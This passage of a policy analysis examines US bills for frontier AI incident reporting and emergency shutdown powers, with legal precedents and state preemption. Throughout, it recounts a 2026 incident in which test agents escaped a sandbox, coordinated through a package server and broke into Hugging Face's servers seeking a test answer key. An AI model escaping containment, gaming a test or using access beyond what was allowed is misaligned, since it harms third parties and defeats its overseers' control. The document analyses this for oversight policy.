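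Safety groups thought the public would get too little in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the draft "falls short of the framework necessary to keep Americans safe", though he praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The low cost to developers did little to persuade these groups, since it could mean that the law would do very little.

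## Would a minimal office be ready in an emergency?

A law that costs developers little is still a poor bargain if the office it creates can't help when a model gets loose. Readiness is the ability to detect an incident, understand it, decide what to do and act before serious harm occurs. RAND Europe's 2025 report on emergency preparedness for AI loss of control divides a response into detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. To do its part, an office would need:

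- detection, so that it hears about an incident while the incident is still going on;
- technical understanding, so that its staff can tell a nuisance from the start of a disaster;
- authority, either its own or a fast route to an official who has some;
- practiced procedures, so that nobody is looking up phone numbers on the day;
- surviving staff, meaning that the people who learned from the last incident still work there.

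### Where Washington stands now

The government is weak on detection because it can't see inside the companies. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, who ran CISA in Trump's first term, advises that security leaders should be able to spot an AI inside their network and shut it down fast. Hugging Face did both, though it took several days. Federal officials can't do either on a private network, so they depend on the developer or the victim to report the incident.

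CAISI is the obvious place for technical expertise, and Transformer reports that people in the field rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, has since left.

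As for authority, the government has only improvised powers like the June export letter, which would have been little use in July.

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI security incidents, but these dealt mainly with people attacking AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their incident response plans. It isn't clear that any agency has rehearsed for a model that attacks someone from inside its developer's network.

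RAND has run an exercise closer to this, in which players acting as the president's senior national security advisers had to respond to deadly cyberattacks of unknown origin. Their sensible options depended heavily on whether the attacker was a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own. The United States faced a milder version of the same problem in July, before anyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

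The July incident would make a good script for a federal drill. On a Thursday, a company announces that unknown AI agents have broken into its servers. The organizers then time how long the players take to find out which developer is running the agents.

### Earlier offices that could investigate but not give orders

Several federal offices have tried to make an industry safer without being able to regulate it. The closest precedent for an AI office, the Cyber Safety Review Board, is discouraging. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, under an executive order from President Biden, to study major cyber incidents the way crash investigators study accidents. The board had no subpoena power, its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time, and CISA provided its staff and money.

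The board still produced useful findings in 2024, when it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group from stealing US officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft soon tied part of its executives' pay to security. An investigator without legal powers can evidently change how a very large company behaves if its findings are specific, public and embarrassing.

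But the board chose its subjects poorly and had even less ability to protect itself from being shut down. The order that created it required it to begin with SolarWinds, a major Russian intrusion discovered in 2020, but it never did a full review of that case. In January 2025 the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in a single memo. That was enough to end the board, because it had no statute or budget of its own. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies, at the time and never finished. The department had not revived it by July 2026.

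Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the 1960s and made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. It has about 400 employees and a budget of roughly $140 million a year. It can subpoena records and witnesses and take charge of wreckage, and it keeps a team of specialists on call to travel to crashes. It can't order an airline or railroad to do anything, but the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

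Even when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has identified a danger and recommended a remedy, action has sometimes taken decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began recommending automatic controls that would stop a train when its crew made a mistake. Railroads resisted the expense for decades. Congress required the controls in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

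Aviation also has a confidential channel for reports of close calls, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The system has no power over anyone and survives largely because pilots find it useful. It costs a few million dollars a year and has received more than two million reports.

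AI companies in 2026 look much like those two airlines. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Any of these cases that happened before July could have been a warning to OpenAI.

However, collecting reports of close calls doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA already had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport since late 2021, including 85 in which the aircraft came very close. The FAA had full authority to reroute the helicopters, but nobody there was required to look for the pattern and act on it.

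The Treasury's Office of Financial Research is the best test of whether secure funding keeps an office strong. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to spot dangers building up in the financial system. It can subpoena data from financial companies, and a charge on the largest ones pays for it, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money each year. It has improved the data on short-term lending markets and publishes a widely used index of financial stress. Its statute and funding have kept it in existence despite several attempts by Republicans in Congress to abolish it, but they haven't kept it fully staffed. Its first Senate-confirmed director took office two and a half years after the law passed, and Trump's first administration cut at least a third of its staff.

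None of the 2026 bills includes all the best features of these offices. The AI Incident Reporting Act provides subpoena power and lets Commerce share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it creates no dedicated staff to read them. The FRONTIER Act provides a confidential channel that the public can use, but no subpoena power. For five years, the AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI the statutory basis that the cyber board lacked.

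### What would a ready office cost?

CAISI has about $15 million this year. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. That implies an AISI budget of just under $90 million, close to the $80 million that the Associated Press comparison suggests.

| Office | Money per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million | Operating, without a statute |
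| CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Bill |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft only |
| Under Secretary for AI Security, FRONTIER Act | None specified, apart from registration fees | Bill |
| AISI (UK) | $80–90 million | Operating |
| NTSB | About $140 million | Operating since 1967 |

Some lawmakers wanted to give CAISI more than $20 million, but Transformer reports that this is the Appropriations Committee's current ceiling and that a House rule prevents bills from exceeding it. Even the $100 million in the June draft would have been an authorization, which allows Congress to provide the money later but doesn't provide it.

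The Under Secretary would be the least ready. The FRONTIER Act creates the job in one line of its definitions and doesn't authorize any money or special hiring. The fees that large developers pay can cover only the cost of registering them. Within 180 days, the new official would have to set up an office, write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing assessors and criteria for deciding when a model or framework has changed significantly, and open two confidential reporting channels. The June draft gave most of this work to CAISI, which already exists, along with the $100 million and the freedom to pay technical experts more than the usual civil service rates.

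Keeping one desk staffed at all times takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and sick leave. Two desks, one for a technical expert and one for someone who can reach the right officials, would need at least ten. At $500,000 per specialist, they would cost $5 million a year, or a third of CAISI's budget, not including any model testing. An on-call rota would be cheaper, and probably good enough for an office that expects a few serious reports a year.

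The office would need to be open on weekends. OpenAI's first alert came on Saturday, June 27. The package server crashed on Saturday, July 4, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over the weekend of July 11 and 12, and the alert that finally led OpenAI to them came on Sunday, July 19.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

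Suppose that all three bills had been in force since January 2026, with their regulations finished, and that each covered OpenAI's prototype. Suppose also, for now, that the event qualifies under each bill. The table gives the last day on which OpenAI could have filed its first report, counting from each point at which it learned something important.

| What OpenAI learned | FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) |
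|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team sees the message board and the internet access | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27: staff trace an alert to a test run | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| July 5: the company opens a security incident | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 19: an alert reveals unusual use of credentials | July 22 | July 26 or sooner | August 3 |
| July 20: staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 or sooner | August 4 |

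OpenAI told the public on July 21, before every deadline in the last two rows, except possibly the shorter one that the AI Incident Reporting Act tells Commerce to set for ongoing dangers. So the reporting duties would have achieved very little if they had begun with the discovery of the attack. Nearly all their value would have come from the first three rows, when OpenAI had evidence of a problem but didn't appreciate how serious it was.

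**May 26 to June 4.** If "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act covers an escape from a sandbox, the Under Secretary would have received a report by Friday, May 29, and would have had to review it. But the bill sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the Under Secretary to tell the Commerce Secretary, who holds the emergency power. It also restricts the reports to staff with a specific need to know, which is a sensible protection against leaks but could delay a call to CISA. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have produced a report by Tuesday, June 2. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to analyze the report, though someone would have to read it to decide whether the danger was ongoing. If they decided it was, ten members of Congress would have heard about it by June 4.

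Neither bill would have allowed an order at this stage. The AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't provide for orders, and the other bill allows them only when a catastrophe is imminent. Agents leaving one another notes on a package server would not have looked like an imminent catastrophe.

**June 27 to July 8.** The June alert would have called for another report, or at least a supplement to the first. An official who had read the May report would have had good reason to question the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue, because the same message board had now turned up twice. Making that connection is the most useful thing a reporting office could have done, and OpenAI's own security leaders did not make it in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report on the July 5 incident would have been due on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet. A report filed that morning would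 have described a problem that OpenAI believed it had fixed.

An agent found the Hugging Face credentials on Friday, July 10. By 17:24 on Saturday, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, according to an agent's notes in OpenAI's timeline. On Sunday they had control of several groups of machines. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. No reporting law would have alerted the government that weekend, because OpenAI itself didn't know about the attack.

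**July 16 to July 20.** Officials would have first learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement on Thursday. They still could not have issued an emergency order, because a FRONTIER Act order has to name a developer and a model, the Kill Switch Act's orders go to the company "at issue", and for four days officials would not have known which company that was. Congress could give the office a much smaller power, to ask every frontier developer whether its models were behind an attack and require each one to check its systems and answer within 24 hours. There are so few frontier developers that the office would have needed to make only a few phone calls, and OpenAI might have found its agents on Friday instead of Monday.

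**July 19 to July 21.** Once OpenAI had made the connection, the Secretary could have considered issuing a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, since such an order doesn't have to wait for a technical assessment. The attack clearly qualified as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it would have been harder to show that the risk was large enough. The bill counts damage to intangible property, which could include software and data. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so if the agents had tampered with those files, the damage could have spread widely. But the agents were looking for an answer key, and OpenAI had begun stopping its test runs on July 19, so a cautious Secretary would probably have waited.

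An order might also have restricted only the prototype and missed another model. On the same Sunday, in a separate test, a model from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra found a signing key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios. Officials would have done better to restrict the activity, for example by suspending all of OpenAI's hacking tests until it had secured its network, but Section 8 allows the Secretary to do this only for models that the order identifies.

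Under present law, OpenAI didn't have to report the hack to any federal office, and no law written for the purpose let a federal office order it to stop. State laws didn't help either. A California emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. LawAI, a legal think tank, found it "far from clear" whether the attack would count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

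The federal response began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when an official said the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that details were still arriving piecemeal. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had less leverage when he asked OpenAI for its logs. The company's August 31 reply pointed him mostly to published material. In a second letter, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs.

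### Would the Kill Switch Act count the attack at all?

The Kill Switch Act's column in the table may be the least reliable, because the bill excludes structured testing. OpenAI's first public statement described an internal evaluation in a "highly isolated environment", which sounds like structured testing.

Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff had not agreed to take part in a test. It would also be strange for a law about loss of control to excuse a company because it lost control of a model during a test.

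OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the exclusion still applies, because the bill excludes both red-teaming and *other* structured testing, which it doesn't define. If a controlled environment is part of what distinguishes red-teaming from other structured tests, a structured test can presumably take place in an uncontrolled one. The attack also grew out of the agents' attempts to solve ExploitGym tasks, although some agents stopped working on their own task and gathered access for the group instead. A court could rule either way, and Homeland Security would have to act before the court ruled.

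The bill covers the harmless events in May more clearly than the attack in July. The message board appeared during training, which isn't obviously a test. The agents were also getting around restrictions without authorization, which the bill gives as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. So the Secretary might have been able to issue an order over the notes on the package server but not over the break-in.

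The bill covers companies by their revenue from "such technology", and OpenAI never sold access to the prototype, so read literally, the bill wouldn't apply to the prototype. It would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. Sol's agents played a smaller part, copying some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, but they were also taking a test.

Congress could fix this by excluding a test only as long as its effects stay inside the test environment. A developer could then provoke its models into the worst behavior it could think of, and would have to report it only if a model reached a person or computer outside the test. The bill would also need to cover models that a company runs but doesn't sell.

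### Is a weak office worse than none?

Critics can reasonably worry that a minimal office would make people feel safer than they are. Congress might consider the problem solved. A developer could truthfully tell reporters that it had complied with every federal requirement. If OpenAI had sent Commerce a short report in May and a junior official had filed it, OpenAI could have pointed out after the attack that the government had known for weeks and raised no objection.

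That is plausible. OpenAI's own staff had full access to the systems involved when they reviewed the June alert, and they decided that the test could continue. An outsider with a two-paragraph report would have found it harder to reach a better decision. The FAA had decades of experience and far more data on helicopters, and it still missed the pattern.

The main reply is that a government can't build expertise in the middle of a crisis. After connecting its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI took 37 days to publish its full account, even though it owned the systems and had help from outside security experts. An agency that had never seen such an incident would take longer. LawAI argues that mandatory reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and that observing real incidents prepares governments to respond to later ones. For example, an official who had read many reports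 of agents escaping through package servers would know what to ask about a new case.

AISI is good evidence for this reply. It has no direct regulatory powers, much like the offices in the lighter American bills, but it has money, long experience of testing frontier models and a close working relationship with Britain's cyber defense agency. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. If a model escaped in Britain, ministers would at least know whom to call. CAISI shows that talent alone isn't enough. It had good people in June, but the administration decided what to do about Anthropic largely without them.

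The reply also assumes that the experts stay. Knowledge of how an incident unfolded is mostly held by the people who worked on it. The cyber board lost its members all at once, and CAISI lost two directors and its head of AI safety within a few months. An office with that much turnover could reassure people without having the expertise to justify it. Fixed terms for the director and competitive pay for technical staff would therefore improve readiness more than another reporting category would.

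A reporting-only office seems better than nothing, as long as outsiders can see how well it is working. The FRONTIER Act's first public accounting of incidents would not be due until January 2028, and it would cover what developers reported but would not have to include what the office did in response. Congress could require the office to publish, every three months, how many reports it received, how many it followed up and how long that took. It could also require an unannounced drill each year and have the results sent to the relevant committees. Poor results would be embarrassing, but they would correct a false impression of safety before a real emergency happened.

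The office also needs someone who must decide whether to pass a warning on. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the assessors of the very largest developers must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. Congress could require the Under Secretary to do the same within 24 hours of reading a report. This would make a warning less likely to be left in the office because nobody was responsible for passing it on, and it would not turn the office into a regulator.

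Even a well-run office would be much more useful in emergencies that build up slowly. The Hugging Face attack built up over two months, and at least three times during them a good question from outside could have prevented it. The break-in itself took a weekend. If the next incident has no build-up, it will be up to the developer's on-call staff to stop it, and the government will be able to help only through what it required them to have in place beforehand.

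## Could courts, presidents or conflicts with state law undo these options?

Requirements set before an incident help only if they are still in force when it happens. A developer could persuade a court to strike them down. A president could leave an emergency power unused, or use it against a company he dislikes. Congress could also weaken oversight by overriding state laws in exchange for federal duties that don't last.

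### Can a law wait for a fact?

Under an if-then law, Congress would write a duty now, and an official would later bring it into force by finding that a model had crossed a threshold. The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, so a developer could argue that the official is really making the law. Lawyers call this a nondelegation challenge, and it rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court has struck down grants of power to the executive on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

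Congress has long passed laws with provisions that take effect only if the President finds that a condition has been met. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and a few other goods duty-free, but listed the duties that would apply if the President found that a country exporting them was treating American goods unfairly. Importers objected that this let the President set taxes. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had already decided what would happen and the President only had to determine whether the condition had occurred.

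Congress can also let officials adjust a number. A 1922 law allowed the President to change tariffs to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad, and he raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

Courts still apply that test generously. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission makes telecom companies pay whatever amount is "sufficient" into the fund, and the challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Six justices held that Congress had done enough by laying out the fund's purposes and limits.

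The model clause for containment should pass easily in its original form. Whether a model broke into a test system in one of 20 attempts is a much narrower question than whether a foreign tariff was unfair. The paragraph that lets CAISI change the test, threshold or safeguards is more vulnerable, because it states no purpose for the changes. A court could probably infer one, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that any change help to identify or contain models able to escape their developer's control. Representative Moran's reporting bill requires its thresholds to identify models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. That purpose is loose, but the Court has accepted standards as vague as "the public interest".

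*Consumers' Research* is also relevant to who certifies the result. A private company calculates the telecom payments, and the Court allowed this because the Commission makes the final decision. If a private assessor's certificate automatically restricted a model, the developer would have a better case against the restriction. Letting an official accept or reject the certificate would largely solve the problem, though it would add some delay.

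Drug law provides a good precedent for standby powers. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though violators could go to prison. But the Court noted that a defendant could still contest the ban at trial. The FRONTIER Act is harsher because someone prosecuted for defying a provisional order might be unable to argue in any court that the order was unlawful, unless the Secretary had since issued a final one.

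### Old emergency laws and new uses

Judges have been much less willing to side with a president who claims a new power under an old emergency law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1977 law letting the President "regulate" imports during an emergency does not authorize tariffs. The Court reasoned that if Congress had meant to grant that power, it would have done so "clearly and with careful constraints" (quoted in Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update*). In 2021 the Court blocked a national ban on evictions that health officials had based on a 1944 law about disease, and in 2023 it blocked a plan to cancel student debt under a law about national emergencies.

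These cases count against improvised shutdowns like the June export letter but are fairly favorable to the 2026 bills. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act explicitly refers to "suspending or restricting" the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, and its time limits and conditions are the kind of constraint the Court was looking for. The AI Kill Switch Act is just as explicit about what the Secretary of Homeland Security may order, but its trigger is so broad that a court might refuse to read it literally if the Secretary shut down a whole company over a trivial incident.

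If a model is unlawfully suspended, winning in court may not help its developer much, because the model could be obsolete by then. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but those rulings were on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision the next February (Congressional Research Service, 2026). OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less time than that.

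### Do developers have a right to stay silent?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard that comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements. They are much stricter when a law makes a business give an opinion on a disputed subject.

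Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where the line might fall for technology companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found the law probably unconstitutional, because those definitions are opinions about contentious subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade group challenged a law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. The trade group won on this point too, even though the assessments would have gone to state officials and not the public. The court objected because the risk in question was exposure to speech the state disliked, and it added that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be allowed.

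This distinction should help laws about loss of control. When an agent breaks into a server, the government objects to the act, regardless of any opinion the agent expressed. Misuse is a harder case because the danger may be information, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. A duty to assess what a model might tell people looks more like the law in *NetChoice* than a duty to report the model's escape does.

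Within a loss-of-control law, some duties are safer than others:

- An incident report that gives the date and describes what happened is mostly factual.
- A test result, such as 12 successes in 12 attempts, is factual too, though a developer might dispute what it means.
- A forecast of catastrophic risk is the most exposed, because experts disagree about how large that risk is.

A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a forecast forces it to tell customers that its product might kill people. It could cite a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which found that the government could not make companies describe their products as not "conflict free" if the minerals in them might have financed a war in central Africa. The same court had upheld mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. This suggests Congress should let developers describe risks in their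 own words, and let them write that they found none. The FRONTIER Act mostly does this, since developers choose their own thresholds.

A court would probably strike down parts of a law rather than all of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required anyone who challenges a whole law on free-speech grounds to show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework but upheld the duty to report incidents confidentially, a reporting-only office could keep working much as before.

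### Who can fire the person with the switch?

Congress has traditionally protected some agencies from political pressure by letting the President dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the President may fire the Federal Trade Commission's members at will, overruling the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

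An AI office that could order a model switched off or write binding rules would be using executive power, so Congress couldn't make it independent by giving it the FTC's old structure. A fixed term for the director would still encourage continuity, but it probably wouldn't stop a president from firing the director early.

A weaker office might keep more independence from the President. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and an office that only analyzed voluntary reports might qualify. Moran's version would not, because the Commerce Secretary would run it and could issue subpoenas and fines. Those powers make developers' reports more reliable, but they also bring the office under the President's control.

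The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to make any official independent of the president. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, without Senate confirmation. The Court did not settle whether a president can directly fire an official whom a department head appointed, but a president could tell the Secretary to do it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation for such jobs, which would give senators some influence over who gets them. It also mentions quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too many seats are empty. Quorum rules might suit a body that sets thresholds, but they would be a bad choice for a shutdown power, because the Senate could disable it by not confirming anyone.

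There is a decent argument for presidential control. Suspending a large developer's models could cost billions of dollars and disrupt hospitals, and voters can hold a president responsible for that in a way they can't hold an independent expert. The majority in *Slaughter* made this argument in general terms.

Congress can still limit what a president does with the office, and the exclusivity clause in section 8 would be one such limit. The main precedent is the Court's 1952 decision against President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who ignored section 8 and shut down an American company's model would be in that position. He might have a stronger case if a foreign army were using the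 model, since the Constitution gives him more authority over war and foreign affairs.

### Refusing to act, or acting against an enemy

Suppose a licensed assessor warns the Commerce Secretary of an imminent danger in a popular model, and the model's developer is on good terms with the White House. The Secretary could ask for more tests, call the evidence inconclusive or not answer. Courts would be very unlikely to intervene. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the FRONTIER Act provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. Congress might not find out, because the Secretary's twice-yearly report has to list the orders issued but not the warnings that led to no order.

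Requiring the Secretary to decide within 72 hours would help with this. A court can order an official to make a decision the law requires, although it can't dictate the answer. But someone harmed by the delay would have to sue, and in an emergency there would hardly be time. The more practical benefit is that a Secretary who gave written reasons for refusing would have to defend them if the danger turned out to be real.

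Now suppose the developer has publicly criticized the President. The Secretary declares the danger too imminent to give advance notice, issues a provisional order and lets it lapse after 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, but only before an officer the Secretary chose. Ordinary court review never begins because there is never a final order. The developer could lose a lot of money without any judge looking at the evidence.

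The bill lets courts hear constitutional claims at any time, but only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. That might not cover a company that accepted the law but argued that a particular order punished it for its speech. Courts would probably hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not use their regulatory power to punish views they dislike, and judges want very clear language before they conclude that Congress has barred a constitutional claim. Congress should still remove the doubt by adding the words "or an order issued under it".

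| Safeguard in the FRONTIER Act | Against misuse | Against refusal to act |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Good for final orders; a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis | None, since a refusal needs no explanation |
| Expiry dates | Good, but 45 days can do a lot of harm | None |
| Reports to Congress | Fast, with a copy of each order due within three days | Poor, since reports needn't mention ignored warnings |
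| Court review | Good for final orders, poor for provisional ones | Almost none |

Written findings let courts check an official's stated reason against the record. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped a Commerce Secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason he was required to give didn't match the record and was evidently contrived. A Secretary who suspended one company's model but spared a rival's with the same test results would also struggle to give a reason that the record supported.

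Reports to Congress are weaker because Congress can't cancel an order on its own. Under a 1983 decision, any measure cancelling an order must go to the President for signature, and a president who approved of the order would veto it. Hearings and bad publicity might still work, particularly when the other party controls a chamber, as Democrats will from January.

Expiry dates are the most dependable protection against misuse because they take effect without further action. Congress could put one on the power itself as well as on each order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from the executive. If section 8 expired after five years, a president who wanted to keep it would have to ask Congress to renew it, and Congress could review how officials had used it.

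These protections do little if a Secretary refuses to act. The FRONTIER Act is designed mainly to stop a Secretary from doing too much, which is understandable after the June shutdown.

### What would the states give up?

Many supporters of a federal law are willing to accept preemption of state law in exchange for it. Developers want one set of rules, and the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. In return, the public would get federal duties that apply nationwide. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much state law is displaced and how durable the federal duties are.

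California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan says section 9 of the FRONTIER Act targets all three. That section would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.

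| State law | What section 9 would probably displace | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publishing a framework; reporting incidents to the state's emergency office | Protection for employees who report violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publishing a detailed framework; reporting incidents; extra reporting rules from the state's new office | The office itself, with much less to do |
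| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | Duties outside the three areas |

All three states could also keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and privacy, their child protection rules, and their control over which AI systems their agencies buy.

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't "new", since they took effect in January 2026. The sponsors obviously meant to override those duties, but judges who focus on a law's text might disregard a summary from a congressional office. Section 9 covers disclosing a developer's safety framework but doesn't mention the separate duty to follow one. California might therefore still be able to require a company to follow its framework, even if it could no longer require the company to publish it.

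More oddly, section 9 displaces the mildest kind of state law but may leave stricter ones alone. It covers disclosure rules, audits and incident reports, but not a state law that made developers keep hacking-capable agents off the internet. On the text alone, California could order a company to contain its models but could not require it to report an escape. Developers would argue that a containment law conflicted with the federal scheme anyway, and they might win.

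Small developers wouldn't have to file catastrophic-risk reports under either federal or state law. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model, so a state couldn't require the reports from a company below the federal threshold. The federal thresholds can only rise, and any increase would exempt more developers.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but only for three years. It would have covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with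 narrower preemption and stronger federal authorities "would be an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption and added an emergency power, but it dropped the three-year limit.

### If the federal duties fell

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Courts normally remove the invalid part and keep the rest, so a developer could get the federal reporting duties struck down while section 9 still blocked the state versions. The states could argue that Congress would never have passed section 9 without the federal duties, but they would have to overcome a strong presumption that the rest of the Act survives. If they lost, the government would keep its emergency power but have much less information about when to use it.

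How much this would matter depends on why the federal duties were struck down. If a court decided that the requirement to publish a framework was compelled speech, the similar duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be struck down for the same reason, and section 9 would have deprived the public of little protection. The loss would be much worse if the problem were specific to the federal law, such as a defect in how the Under Secretary was appointed, because section 9 would block state laws that would have survived that challenge.

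The federal duties could also fail without a lawsuit. An administration that disliked them might write weak rules for frameworks, leave the Under Secretary's job empty or never seek a fine. State attorneys general could still enforce some of the federal duties, but they couldn't write the missing rules. Congress could fix most of this with one sentence saying that section 9 blocks state law on a subject only while a federal duty on that subject is in force.

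### A floor for the states

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. The outline, described by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority". These provisions are close to the FRONTIER Act's, and the main difference is that Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections.

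| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | SAFE AI Act (November outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None that are stronger than the federal rules |
| How long | Three years | No end date | Not applicable |
| If a court struck down the federal duties | States would probably wait for the three years to end | States would probably stay blocked | Stronger state laws would continue |

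The scheme would be sturdier if federal law set a minimum and let states require more. If a court or a president blocked the federal duties, California could keep collecting reports, and nearly all the developers most likely to cause an incident are there. States could also try out a containment rule before Congress was ready to adopt one.

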